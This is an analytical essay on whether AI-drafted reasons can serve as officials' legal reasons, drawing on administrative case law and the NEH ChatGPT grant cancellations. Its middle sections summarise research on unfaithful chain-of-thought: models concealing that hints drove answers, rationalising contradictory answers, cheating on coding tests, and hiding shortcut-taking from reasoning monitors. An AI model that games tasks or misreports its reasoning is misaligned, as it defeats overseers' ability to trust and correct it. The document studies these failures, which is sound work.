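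In *Charkaoui* (2007), Canada's Supreme Court held that it was unfair for the government to detain foreigners as security threats on evidence shown only to a judge. Parliament then created special advocates, lawyers with security clearance who read the secret evidence and argue for the detainee. Their main handicap is that, once they have seen the evidence, they generally need a judge's permission to discuss the case with the detainee.

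AI drafting weakens the discipline that writing secret reasons imposes, because a model asked for a rationale will usually produce one. A commander could use a second model as a critic, and in Case B it might quickly suggest that the long crates contain medical equipment. But if it reads only the same file, it cannot find out whether patients sleep at the clinic. An officer assigned to argue for the clinic could request another drone flight, and could put the request in writing if the commander refused.

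## Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

A language model can write a plausible rationale for almost any recommendation, so the reasons in an AI draft may have had nothing to do with the decision. Courts have long faced the same problem with human officials. Courts have strict rules about when an official must give a reason, but they rarely let anyone investigate whether the reason was sincere.

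### Grounds given too late

The American rule comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). A utility holding company needed the Commission's approval to reorganise. While the Commission was considering the plans, the company's managers bought 12,407 preferred shares, which would have become more than 10 per cent of the new company's common stock. The Commission accepted that they had acted honestly, disclosed everything and paid a fair price. It still made them surrender the shares at cost plus 4 per cent interest, because it believed the courts had long forbidden such purchases by people in positions of trust.

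The Supreme Court read the cases that the Commission had cited and found no such prohibition. The Commission then argued instead that its long experience of reorganisations had taught it how much managers can gain by controlling the timing. That may have been a good reason, but the Commission had not relied on it when it made the order. The Court judged the order only on the grounds "upon which the record discloses that its action was based".

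An appeal court can uphold a lower court's judgment for a reason the lower court never gave, but a court reviewing an agency's decision cannot do the same. Congress has entrusted certain judgments to agencies alone, and a court that supplied the missing reason would be making the agency's decision. *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* argues that the rule therefore rests on more than distrust of agency lawyers.

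The rule against after-the-fact reasons still allows an agency to reach the same result. When the case went back, the Commission relied on its own experience and again refused to let the managers convert their shares. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld that decision in 1947.

Ping argues from *Chenery*, in *Iterative Reasoning, Arbitrary Results*, that a government model should be able to describe the steps it actually took, because agencies cannot defend their choices with later justifications. This reads too much into the case if a human makes the decision. Suppose the model in Case A settles on 25 hours before it writes its explanation. The council has decided nothing until the officer acts, so a draft she reads beforehand is not an after-the-fact reason in the *Chenery* sense. Ping's argument is stronger if an agency lets the model decide, because there is then no later human decision for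 the explanation to support.

### Contrived reasons

An official can also give a reason on time without meaning it. The leading American case is the Supreme Court's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). In March 2018 the Secretary of Commerce, Wilbur Ross, decided to add a question about citizenship to the 2020 census. He said the Justice Department had asked for the data to help enforce the Voting Rights Act. The Court found his choice reasonable given the evidence about data quality and response rates, but it sent the decision back because his explanation did not fit the history of how it was made.

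Ross had begun working on the question about a week after taking office, and nothing in the record connected that early work with the Voting Rights Act. His policy director did not know why Ross wanted the question, but thought his own job was to "find the best rationale". The director tried and failed to get a request for the data from the Department of Homeland Security and from an immigration office in the Justice Department. Ross himself then contacted the Attorney General, and Commerce staff contributed heavily to the Justice Department's letter requesting the data. The Census Bureau offered to discuss other ways to meet the Justice Department's need, but the department declined. The Court concluded that the only reason Ross had given "seems to have been contrived".

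The Court limited this ruling. Judges normally look only at the explanation the agency gave at the time and the existing administrative record, which is the material its decision-makers considered. They cannot reject a stated reason merely because the official also had unstated reasons, which are often political in policy decisions. They may inquire into an official's thinking only after a "strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior". Even in this case, the Court held that the trial judge had ordered evidence from outside the record too early, although the order was largely justified in hindsight by more than 12,000 pages of internal material that the parties later agreed to add to the record.

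Justice Thomas, joined by two colleagues, objected that the Court had never before overturned an agency decision solely because it doubted that an otherwise adequate rationale was sincere. He thought the record would almost never contain enough evidence that a stated reason had played no part. Justice Alito went further, writing that federal judges have no authority to ask whether the reasons Ross gave were "his only reasons or his real reasons" (quoted in WRAL's *Supreme Court Leaves Citizenship Question on Census in Doubt*).

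AI makes Thomas's prediction more likely to come true. Ross's staff had to approach other departments to find a rationale, and they left extensive evidence of the search. A policy director with a language model could get ten usable rationales within a minute without contacting anyone. His prompt would be excellent evidence of pretext if he kept it. Otherwise, the record might contain only the decision and a well-written reason for it.

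### English courts and the second letter

English courts sometimes hold an authority to its stated reasons even when an official swears that the true reasons were different. In *Regina v Westminster City Council Ex Parte Ermakov*, decided in 1995, a man who had moved from Greece applied to a London council for emergency housing. The council wrote to Greece to check his account, received no reply, and refused him. An officer later said in an affidavit that the real reason for the refusal was that the man had accommodation available in Greece.

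The Court of Appeal did not let the council change its reasons. Officials can use later evidence to correct a slip in transcription or clarify an obscure phrase, but that evidence should generally provide "elucidation not fundamental alteration, confirmation not contradiction". UK Human Rights Blog's *When a decision-maker gives retro-reasons* (2013) describes a planning case in which the same court applied this rule. The trial judge had accepted evidence from the committee's meeting that its formal reasons were wrong. The Court of Appeal disregarded that evidence because it contradicted the official record.

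As in America, the authority can decide again. In the Upper Tribunal's *R (on the application of Ellis) v Secretary of State* (2020), Mr Ellis, a Jamaican man, had lived in Britain on temporary permission for more than six years. Under Home Office policy, people in his position would normally receive permanent permission, but an official gave him three more years without explaining why. He challenged the decision, and after a judge allowed the case to proceed, the official sent a second letter citing Mr Ellis's criminal convictions. Mr Justice Chamberlain would not treat that letter as an explanation of the first decision, because the official had originally given no reasons that it could clarify. But he accepted it as a fresh decision with a lawful reason, and Mr Ellis received no remedy.

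A language model makes a second letter much easier to produce. If the woman in Case A challenged the council's generic letter, the council could have a specific one ready the same afternoon. Even if that letter were good, it would not show that anyone had considered her case again.

### The first experiments on faithfulness

Lawyers test whether an official's explanation is sincere by comparing it with emails, minutes and dates. Researchers test whether a model's stated reasons match the factors that produced its answer, a property called faithfulness. They change the model's input and check whether its explanation reflects the change.

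*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) was an influential early test of whether models' stated reasons are the real ones. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions from 13 reasoning tasks. In one version, they put worked examples before each question and arranged the options so that the correct answer to every example was (A). In another, the user suggested an answer. These cues lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points, and the models wrote reasoning in support of the wrong answers. The researchers checked 426 explanations that supported an answer the cue favoured, and only one mentioned the cue.

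Another test used two versions of short, ambiguous stories about two people of, for example, different races, with the details about each person swapped in the second version. The models sometimes treated a detail as incriminating for one person but discounted it for the other. Each explanation looked reasonable unless the reader compared it with the explanation for the other version.

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether the model needed its chain of thought at all. They cut the chain off partway and made the model answer at once, or inserted a mistake and let the model continue. Overall, cutting the chain off changed the answer 44 per cent of the time on a set of algebra problems, but less than 10 per cent of the time on three sets of school science questions. On most tasks, larger models depended less on what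 they had written.

A model's written reasoning may correctly describe the grounds for its answer even if the model would have given the same answer without it, just as a doctor who recognises measles at a glance can list the right symptoms afterwards. Lanham's tests measure whether the text affected the answer, so they can't show whether it was true.

### Reasoning models

Developers have since trained models to work through a problem at length before answering. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two of these, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked each question with and without a hint. Some hints were innocent, such as a user's suggestion, and others were improper, such as a message telling the model that it had gained unauthorised access to the answer.

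If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint was very probably the cause, so the researchers checked whether the chain of thought mentioned it. On average, Claude's did 25 per cent of the time and R1's 39 per cent. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) gives the figure as less than 20 per cent, which was true in many individual settings but not on average. The same literature review notes that reasoning models are still more faithful than non-reasoning models.

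In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin and colleagues looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting hints. They asked models thousands of paired questions, such as whether one river is longer than another and whether the second is longer than the first. Some models answered yes to both and argued for each answer, changing a fact or a standard of comparison to fit. GPT-4o mini produced this kind of rationalisation on 13 per cent of pairs, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning switched on did so on 0.04 per cent.

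Even incomplete reasoning can help a supervisor. Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026) describes OpenAI research from 2025 on models that cheated on programming tasks by ending the tests early. A monitor that saw only a model's actions caught 60 per cent of these cases, while one that could also read its reasoning caught 95 per cent.

### Results from 2026

The newest work is more encouraging in some respects. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) tested eleven models with hints that took some work to decode, such as multiplying large numbers or solving a logic puzzle. A model that cannot decode a hint without writing out the steps can hardly hide that it used the hint. The researchers expected models to use hints silently more often when they could decode them internally. But in every combination of model and hint type, models followed a hint without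 mentioning it at most 30 per cent of the time. Nobody had told the models to hide anything, and they tended to write out their reasoning even when they did not need to.

This is less reassuring about the factors that administrative law most often forbids, such as a claimant's sex, postcode or foreign surname. A model does not have to decode these, so it can use them without writing anything down.

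Other studies looked inside the models. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) describes an experiment by Mirtaheri and Belkin, who trained simple classifiers, called probes, on a model's internal numbers. The probes predicted whether the model would use a hint before it wrote any reasoning, and they were as accurate as an AI monitor that had read the whole chain of thought. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work by Boppana and colleagues in which models kept writing reasoning long after they had settled on an answer. An agency that runs its own model could use probes like these, but a council that rents one over the internet usually cannot see the internal numbers.

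Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. A model can learn to earn a high score by taking shortcuts instead of doing the task properly. Google described a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts had accidentally affected the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26 per cent over the run, while words about shortcuts in its reasoning fell by 61 per cent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

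If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26 per cent, then for every 100 shortcuts the model took at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, it took 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned. The number mentioned would have fallen from 89 to 80, so someone who read only the reasoning could have thought the model was taking fewer shortcuts. In a comparable run without this penalty, mentions stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change.

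A supplier could put similar pressure on a model that drafts decisions. Suppose the supplier trains the model to produce letters that survive appeals, and letters that mention the council's budget tend to lose. The model might learn not to mention the budget while still letting the budget influence the number of hours.

### How far the tests apply to official decisions

The percentages in these studies are easy to misread because each has a different denominator.

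| Test | What the percentage measures | A similar situation in Case A |
|---|---|---|
| Hints (Chen and colleagues) | Of the answers that changed to match a hint, the share whose reasoning mentioned it | The officer types "I was thinking of about 25 hours" before asking for a recommendation |
| Interrupted reasoning (Lanham and colleagues) | How often the answer changes | Someone deletes half the model's reasoning and asks for a figure |
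| Reversed questions (Arcuschin and colleagues) | Of all pairs of questions, the share with contradictory answers and arguments for both | The officer asks whether the woman's needs have fallen, then whether they have stayed the same |
| Penalised reasoning (Google) | Of the shortcuts taken, the share the model did not mention | A supplier trains the model not to write about cost |

Chen's figure for Claude does not mean that 75 per cent of its explanations were false. Suppose an improper cue changes the recommendation in 4 of every 100 care reviews, and the model mentions the cue in one of those four. Then 3 letters in 100 would omit a cue that changed the recommendation, which is still serious for a council that sends thousands of letters a year.

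Nobody can calculate from these experiments how often such failures would occur at a council, because researchers plant hints to produce them. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) describes this method as eliciting "an existing failure mode" for measurement. The method provides little evidence of how often real files contain similar hints. Care files do contain plausible ones, including last year's hours, a manager's email about savings and the officer's own first guess.

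Exam questions also have right answers, so researchers can tell that a cue misled a model when the model chooses a wrong option. No answer key exists for the number of hours a disabled woman needs. A cue may have more influence where several answers are defensible, and that influence would be harder to notice.

The experiments mostly measured the chain of thought, and a decision letter is a further step away from that. In Case A, the model might write in its chain of thought that the council's earlier decisions suggest 25 hours, then leave this out of a letter that discusses only the therapist's assessment. The chain of thought would be faithful, but that would not help the officer if she saw only the unfaithful letter.

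Finally, faithfulness varied widely even among models tested in the same year, and GPT-3.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are long out of date. A council would therefore need results from testing the model it uses on files like its own.

### The argument from authenticity

A simple argument connects the case law with the experiments:

1. The law requires officials to state the actual ground of their decision.
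2. A model's rationale may not describe what produced its recommendation.
3. A model's rationale therefore cannot serve as the reason for a decision.

The argument depends on a stricter duty than the law imposes. The Court would have upheld Ross's decision if the Voting Rights Act had played a genuine part in it, even if he also had political motives. In *Ermakov* the court refused to act on evidence of the true ground because the council had produced it too late. It is more accurate to say that officials must state their grounds when they decide, and must not offer a ground that played no part. An officer who cuts someone's care because of a therapist's assessment, and is also glad to save money, can cite the assessment alone, unless the saving affected her decision and the law forbids her to consider it.

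The experiments provide good evidence that a model's rationale may not describe what produced its recommendation. Witnesses may also be wrong about their own motives, but courts still hear them and look for other evidence. The experiments therefore justify only the conclusion that nobody should assume a model's rationale is accurate in this sense unless someone has checked.

The more serious problem is that the argument draws a conclusion about the official's decision from the model's recommendation, when the law is concerned with the official's ground. Suppose the officer in Case A reads the therapist's assessment and the care workers' notes, works out the hours herself, and finds that the draft letter explains her conclusion well. The therapist's assessment is then her ground, even if the model arrived at 25 because of last year's figure.

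Now suppose she accepts 25 because the model is usually right, and signs the letter without opening the file. The letter gives the therapist's assessment as the reason for the decision, but that assessment played no part in her thinking. The census case involved a similar mismatch, except that Ross's staff went looking for a rationale, while she may sincerely believe the one she was sent.

The Regulatory Review's *AI as “Arbitrary” Intelligence* draws the same comparison between unfaithful AI explanations and pretext. But the difference in intention would matter in an American court, which normally requires a strong showing of bad faith before it will inquire into an official's thinking. An officer who trusts the AI's explanation has probably not acted in bad faith, so her letter could be harder to challenge than Ross's memorandum even if it misstated the basis of the decision just as badly.

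The officer could avoid the mismatch by writing that the council chose 25 hours because its model recommended that figure, and that experienced officers had agreed with the model in nine out of ten past cases. This would be true, but it would fail the test in *Porter* because it would not tell the woman which of her needs the council thought had changed. An officer who simply defers to a model therefore cannot give a reason that is both adequate and her own.

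The choice is less stark for general rules, which can rest on averages more easily than a decision about whether one woman can cook. *Machine Rulemaking*, a 2025 note in the Harvard Law Review, imagines that the US Food and Drug Administration has a model that predicts serious side effects. The model predicts that drugs with a certain combination of features are dangerous for children, but nobody can explain why. The agency requires extra testing for those drugs because the model's past predictions have been accurate. According to the note, an agency can probably satisfy a court in such cases with evidence about how it designed, trained and tested the model. The agency would then be openly stating its real reason, which is the model's reliability, although the note concedes that this sometimes defeats the purposes of the law.

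### People also misreport their reasons

Human officials are unreliable about their own reasons too. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which they asked passers-by to choose the best of four pairs of stockings that were in fact identical. Forty per cent chose the pair on the far right and 12 per cent the pair on the far left. When asked why, people talked about the stockings, and none mentioned the pair's position. When the researchers suggested that position might have mattered, almost everyone denied it.

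Later psychologists have questioned what this proves. Newell and Shanks pointed out in 2014 that people may have inspected the stockings from left to right and kept the last pair if it seemed no worse than the others. Position would then have influenced the choice only indirectly, and people would have been right to deny choosing the pair for its position.

An experiment by Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) is harder to explain this way. The researchers showed people two photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. On some trials, they used sleight of hand to give people the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they justified a choice they had not made, sometimes by praising features that only the rejected face had.

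These findings show that the reasons humans state are not always their real ones, so AI reasons cannbe rejected on the assumption that they are. The Regulatory Review replies that courts tolerate hidden human motives only because they cannot avoid them, and that human officials have oaths, whistleblower protection and transparency laws to keep them honest. This reply is weaker if a human still decides, because an officer who signs an AI draft works under the same safeguards as one who writes her own letter.

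A better reply is that the two sources of error can combine. If people readily explain choices they never made, an officer who has just read a persuasive draft may sincerely remember its reasons as her own. Asking her later whether the therapist's assessment convinced her would then be a poor way to find out.

One caseworker's prejudice affects the files she handles, while a cue that influences a widely used model can affect every council that rents it. However, reviewers can test the model by giving it the same file with one fact changed, which they can't do with a person who remembers the first version.

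### Checking the recommendation on its merits

How a model reached its answer may not matter if a person can check whether the answer is right. A mathematician can verify a proof without knowing how anyone found it. Similarly, the council officer could check every fact in the specific letter against the file, including the therapist's visit and the count of bad days. If everything in the letter is true and supports 25 hours, how the model reached that number seems unimportant.

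This objection is strong where the facts and the rules leave only one answer. The Regulatory Review describes software that Arkansas introduced to assess how much home care disabled people needed. The software reduced an amputee's care because he had no "foot problems", an error that anyone can recognize without examining how the software works.

Care decisions often have a range of acceptable answers, so a hidden factor can affect the result without making it look wrong. Suppose anything from 24 to 30 hours a week would be defensible for someone with the woman's needs, and the model proposes 25 for women and 28 for men. An officer who checked either figure against the file would find it acceptable. Both letters could be accurate and well argued, and the council would still be giving women three hours less a week because of their sex.

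An improper factor like this can make a decision unlawful even if the council could have reached the same figure properly. The Regulatory Review gives the example of an experimental Amazon recruitment model that gave lower ratings to CVs containing the word "women's". Amazon abandoned the project because it could not guarantee that the model would be free of bias. A manager reading one low rating would have been unlikely to spot the pattern.

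The same article argues that if a model's training data include racist posts, an agency that relies on the model is in some respect considering race. This goes too far, because a caseworker who has read racist posts has not considered race in a claim unless the posts influence how she handles it. An investigator can examine whether race changed the model's recommendation by comparing many cases or by altering the claim file and running the model again.

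Checking the letter also covers only the evidence that the model included. The officer can confirm that the occupational therapist saw the woman cook, but she will not learn from the letter that the therapist also wrote "exhausted afterwards" two pages later. To find that, the officer has to read the file and form her own view of what the woman needs, and the model's reasons then matter much less.

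### Why the model's real reasons matter in Case B

Targeting law depends on what the commander reasonably believed after taking feasible precautions, so an attack is not unlawful merely because the model's stated reasons were not its real ones. But the commander cannot judge how strong the evidence is without knowing how the model came to nominate the warehouse.

The rationale mentions night-time lorries, long crates and a call about a delivery. Suppose the model nominated the building because its address was on an old target list, and then searched the intelligence for support. The three signs could still be genuine, but they would be much weaker evidence of a weapons store than if they had led to the nomination, as the commander will naturally assume they did.

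A weapons store might have 20 possible signs, each of which also appears at one ordinary warehouse in ten, independently of the others. If analysts chose three signs in advance, only one ordinary warehouse in 1,000 would show all three. If a model searched for all 20 and reported whatever it found, about one ordinary warehouse in three would show at least three.

The commander cannot tell from the rationale which of these happened. Staff could run the model again without the old list and see whether it still nominated the warehouse. They could also give it the data on 50 ordinary warehouses nearby, ask it to argue that each was a weapons store, and count how many of the arguments looked as convincing as the original rationale.

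## Whose reasons they are when an official signs an AI draft

A letter can be adequate and factually correct without containing the reasons of the official who signed it. The officer in Case A adopts the model's draft if she considers the woman's case, agrees with the draft and takes its reasons as her own. If she signs without considering the case, she is rubber-stamping. Delegation means that the person the law gave a power to passes it to someone else, who must then consider the case instead.

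Senior officials lawfully adopt their staff's drafts every day, and they can delegate decisions if the statute allows it. But when the official is supposed to make the decision, signing a draft without considering it is usually unlawful, so courts have had to work out how much the official must do personally.

### How much an official can leave to staff

The American rule comes from a long dispute over livestock markets. In 1933 the Secretary of Agriculture fixed the maximum fees that agents could charge at the Kansas City stockyards. The agents sued, alleging that he had neither heard nor read the evidence. In *Morgan v United States* (1936), the Supreme Court held that "the one who decides must hear", but it allowed an examiner to take the evidence and staff to analyse it, provided that the Secretary considered the evidence himself before deciding.

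When the dispute returned in 1938, the Secretary testified that he had dipped into the record, taken the agents' briefs home to read and discussed the proposed findings with his staff. The Court did not object to any of that, but it overturned his order because the officials who had argued the case against the agents had also drafted the findings, and the agents had no chance to see or answer them. In 1941 the Court added that nobody should have questioned the Secretary about how he had studied the record.

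An officer who read an AI draft, looked through the file and phoned the therapist would have done about as much as the Secretary did. An officer who read only the draft would have done less, but under the 1941 ruling an American court would rarely let anyone question her about it. The 1938 ruling is also relevant to AI, because a model that builds the case for a cut and then drafts the findings does both jobs that the department's officials had combined.

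English law lets ministers leave more to others. In *Carltona* (1943), the owners of a food factory objected that a civil servant, not the minister, had decided to requisition it. The Court of Appeal held that ministers have far too many functions to perform each personally, so a responsible official can act in the minister's name. The law treats the official's decision as the minister's own, and the minister answers to Parliament for choosing a suitable official.

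*Carltona* is hard to extend to a model, because a model is not an official and nobody can discipline it or question it about its work in the ordinary way. Councils have even less freedom, because the Local Government Act 1972 lets an English council pass its functions to a committee, a sub-committee, an officer or another council, and software is not on the list. The officer in an English version of Case A can use the model for help, but the council probably cannot make it the decision-maker without new legislation.

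An official can also give up a decision without formally delegating it. The rule against fettering discretion forbids officials to apply a policy so rigidly that they stop considering individual cases. In *British Oxygen* (1970), the House of Lords allowed a ministry to refuse grants for items costing less than £25, so long as it would still listen to an applicant with something new to say. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing* (1970), a minister refused permission for a gravel pit because his policy was to refuse whenever the agriculture minister objected. The High Court quashed the refusal because he had in effect let his colleague decide.

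The officer who approved all 300 of the model's recommendations may have broken this rule. She fettered her discretion if she would have followed the model whatever the woman said about her bad days. The number of approvals alone does not prove this, since the officer might have considered each case and agreed.

### Summaries, and letters that nobody composed

*Tickner v Chapman* (1995) is the leading Australian case on officials who rely on summaries. Robert Tickner, the minister for Aboriginal affairs, had banned a bridge to Hindmarsh Island in South Australia for 25 years to protect places sacred to Aboriginal women. The statute required him to consider the representations people made, and there were about 400. Some of the material was in envelopes marked for women only, so he had a female adviser read it for him.

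The Federal Court of Australia overturned the ban. It held that considering a representation requires "an active intellectual process" directed at it. Staff could sort the representations and summarise some of them, but the minister could not consider material without knowing what it contained.

Under this test, an AI summary of the woman's file might be enough if it included everything important. The officer cannot tell from the summary alone whether it does, so she would need to read at least the documents central to the dispute, here the therapist's assessment and the woman's own account.

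The same court went further in *Pintarich* (2018). A tax official entered some details into a template, and a computer produced a letter that he did not check before it went out. Mr Pintarich understood the letter to mean that about A$839,000 would settle his debt, including interest. He paid, and the tax office then asked for the interest. The court held, by two to one, that the tax office had never decided to waive the interest, because a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward sign of it. Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal concept of a decision must change now that machines do part or all of the work.

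*Pintarich* could help the woman in Case A. If the council's system sent her the letter before any officer had formed a view, she could argue that the council had not yet decided anything and that she should keep her 40 hours. But the same reasoning would hurt someone who received a letter increasing her care and hired a carer because of it. Kerr's approach is fairer to people who rely on official letters, because an authority should not be able to disown a letter by proving that nobody there had thought about it.

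### The humanities grants

The main test of AI-written reasons so far is *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (NEH), which Colleen McMahon, a federal judge in New York, ruled on on 7 May 2026. The NEH is a federal agency that funds research, museums and archives. In April 2025 the government cancelled more than 1,400 NEH grants, worth over $100 million. Scholarly associations, the Authors Guild and several grant-holders sued.

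By law the NEH's chair awards the grants, normally after a recommendation from a council of private citizens. Expert panels and staff review each application first. Chairs have accepted the council's recommendations more than 90 per cent of the time because they trust this process, and McMahon did not criticise them for doing so.

The cancellations followed a different process. President Trump had ordered agencies to stop funding "diversity, equity and inclusion" (DEI) and some related subjects, and NEH staff rated recent grants by their connection to these subjects. Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House body set up to cut spending, then took over the review. Both were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government or managed grants before.

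Fox wanted to find more grants to cancel among those the staff had rated as unconnected with DEI. He pasted the short description of each into ChatGPT with a standard prompt, which began "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The model had to answer yes or no and give an explanation in less than 120 characters, about 20 words. Fox did not define DEI and did not know how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

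One grant would have preserved recordings of Boston Pops concerts from 1958 to 1979. According to ChatGPT, making them available "promotes diversity, equity, and inclusion by sharing valuable cultural heritage". It linked restoring a Dutch colonial house in Albany to DEI because the project would celebrate the period's architecture and culture. It also answered yes for a series of discussions about Chinese American veterans, because the project would recognise their contributions. It answered no for a programme in which veterans and others in West Texas would discuss war literature, because that project "focuses on veterans".

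McMahon suggested that ChatGPT might have invented reasons to satisfy a user who evidently wanted them. That is possible, but the model answered no for some grants. The words "at all" in the prompt may explain many of the odd results, since almost any humanities project has some connection with culture or inclusion.

Fox copied the answers word for word into a spreadsheet and sent lists that included them to Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chair. Nobody told McDonald that ChatGPT had written the rationales. He later testified that he did not consider AI suitable for choosing grants to cancel, and agreed that several rationales showed no link to DEI. On 1 April 2025 he had asked Fox to spare the grants whose rationales showed no such link, but added, "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendations. DOGE staff then drafted the cancellation letters, typed McDonald's signature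 on them and sent them from addresses outside the agency.

The letters did not include ChatGPT's rationales. The agency told the grant-holders only that their grants no longer served its needs and priorities and that it was redirecting its money to further the President's agenda. The rationales emerged during the lawsuit, after a dispute over the government's incomplete record.

### What the court decided

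McMahon declared the cancellations unlawful and ordered the government to rescind them. Her reasons concerned the Constitution and the limits of DOGE's power.

| Question | Ruling |
|---|---|
| Did the cancellations violate the First Amendment? | Yes: the government penalised viewpoints it associated with DEI, and grants it associated with the Biden administration |
| Did they violate equal protection under the Fifth Amendment? | Yes: the government used race, religion, sex and other protected characteristics to choose grants |
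| Did DOGE have legal authority to choose and cancel the grants? | No |
| Were the cancellations arbitrary and capricious under the Administrative Procedure Act? | Not decided |
| Can an official adopt AI-written reasons after considering the matter? | Not decided |

McDonald testified that he had been "the final decider". McMahon rejected this because McDonald had told Fox the opposite at the time and could not explain why some grants had survived when similar ones had not. She called his name on the letters a "fig leaf". The use of AI made no difference to the ruling on authority. Congress had given DOGE no power over the grants, so the cancellations would have been just as unauthorised if Fox had written every rationale himself.

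The government also argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any discrimination in the classifications. McMahon rejected this argument. DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and set the test, and the government could not name a single grant that Fox had saved because he disagreed with ChatGPT. She held that when officials adopt AI-generated classifications as part of an official action, the classifications become the government's own "for constitutional purposes".

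Adopting a rationale in this sense requires much less than it does in the law on reasons. McMahon was deciding who is responsible for discrimination, and an official who copies a discriminatory rationale without thinking is still responsible for it. To satisfy a duty to give reasons, an official must also consider the matter. The government can therefore be liable for a rationale that none of its officials properly considered.

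The ruling leaves the NEH free to cancel grants in future on lawful, individual grounds. Nothing in it would forbid McDonald from using ChatGPT to find grants whose holders had broken their terms, if he read each file and discarded the bad rationales. McMahon's scorn for the actual rationales suggests that many would have failed arbitrary-and-capricious review, but she did not apply that test.

The government appealed on 6 July 2026, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities* still listed the case as ongoing in late August. ACLS, one of the associations that sued, says the plaintiffs have a separate appeal about closed NEH offices and programmes.

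McMahon's First Amendment ruling has since gained some indirect support. She relied partly on an appeals court's decision about cancelled grants to University of California researchers (CBS News, *Supreme Court rejects case on Trump's bid to cut research grants*, 2026). The Dispute Index's *Supreme Court turns away Trump appeal on UC research grant cuts* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court declined on 16 November to hear the government's appeal in that case, so the decision stands. But the refusal does not mean the justices agree with the decision, and it does not bind the court that will hear the NEH appeal.

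### Five minutes and twelve minutes

Other AI projects are meant to include a human check but leave little time for it. In 2024 Nevada's unemployment agency announced a tool, built with Google, that would analyse transcripts of appeal hearings and draft the rulings. The agency expected the tool to cut the time needed to write a ruling from three hours to five minutes in some cases, and promised that a person would review every draft. Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services told Gizmodo, a technology news site, that the state would save that much time only if the review was cursory.

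A referee who reads 250 words a minute can read 1,250 words in five minutes. That may be enough for the draft, but not for the transcript of an hour's hearing, which may be 9,000 words long. Shah's criticism is weaker if the referee who signs also held the hearing, because she has heard the witnesses and may already know how she will decide. Much of the three hours may have been spent typing, but she would still lose the benefit of composing the reasons herself. If a different referee signs, five minutes is not enough time to consider the appeal.

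One proposal for using AI to draft the repeal of American federal regulations allowed 12 minutes for human review. This is more than twice Nevada's time, but the task is much larger. A reviewer could read about 3,000 words in that time, but the public comments on a repeal can run to thousands of pages. Unless other officials had already done the analysis that *State Farm* requires, the reviewer would have time only to proofread the draft.

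### Whether officials can delegate the thinking

Pasquale argues that officials cannot delegate thinking. On this view, an official who signs a model's reasons has not reasoned, however good the text is. Adam Samaha, a law professor at New York University, partly defends rubber-stamping.

One argument for rubber-stamping is that review can make decisions worse. Suppose a model makes mistakes in 2 of every 100 files. A council officer who reviews all 100 catches 1 of those mistakes but wrongly overrules the model in 3 other files. The council then makes 4 mistakes instead of 2, and has paid for the officer's time. If the files concern parking permits, the council might do better to let her sign them unread and spend the time on appeals.

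The argument depends on knowing how often the model is wrong, which is much easier for parking permits than for care hours. It is also a better argument for openly delegating the decision than for a meaningless signature. A legislature that trusts the model can authorise it to decide and give people a quick appeal to a human. If the statute instead entitles the woman to have an officer consider her needs, the model's good record does not allow the council to withdraw that right.

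Pasquale's view goes too far if it rules out relying on other people's analysis, since the Secretary in *Morgan* and every chair of the NEH relied on it. The chairs had good reason to agree with their advisers, who had read the applications. ChatGPT had only a short description of each project, so a chair had little reason to defer to it.

Defenders of AI drafting often compare models with law clerks, the young lawyers who draft many American judges' opinions. Courts readily accept that a judge's words may come from someone else. In *Cojocaru* (2013), a Canadian trial judge had copied 321 of the 368 paragraphs in his judgment from the winning side's submissions. The Supreme Court of Canada held that copying alone did not invalidate the judgment. The losing side had to show that a reasonable person would conclude that the judge had not put his mind to the issues. The judge had rejected some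 of the winning side's arguments, which helped to show that he had considered the issues.

The analogy with clerks supports adoption, but not signing a draft unread. A judge has usually read the briefs or heard the argument before a clerk's draft arrives, and often tells the clerk which side should win. In Case A the model proposes the result as well as the words. A judge can also ask a clerk why a draft omits a document and expect an answer based on memory, whereas a model's account of its own reasoning may be wrong. The analogy would fit better if the officer visited the woman, settled on a number of hours and then asked the model to write up that decision.

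### Experiments on following AI advice

Reviewing a draft protects people only if the reviewer notices when it is wrong. The best-known experiments with civil servants are less alarming than the NEH case. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three studies in the Netherlands with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, and the participants in the third were civil servants. Some people received a prediction from an algorithm, and others received the same prediction from a human expert. Those who received it from the algorithm were no more likely to follow it.

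This does not prove that officials judge AI advice well, because they may also follow human experts too readily. The study with civil servants also took place soon after a scandal in which the Dutch authorities used a discriminatory algorithm against families claiming childcare benefits, so the participants may have been unusually wary.

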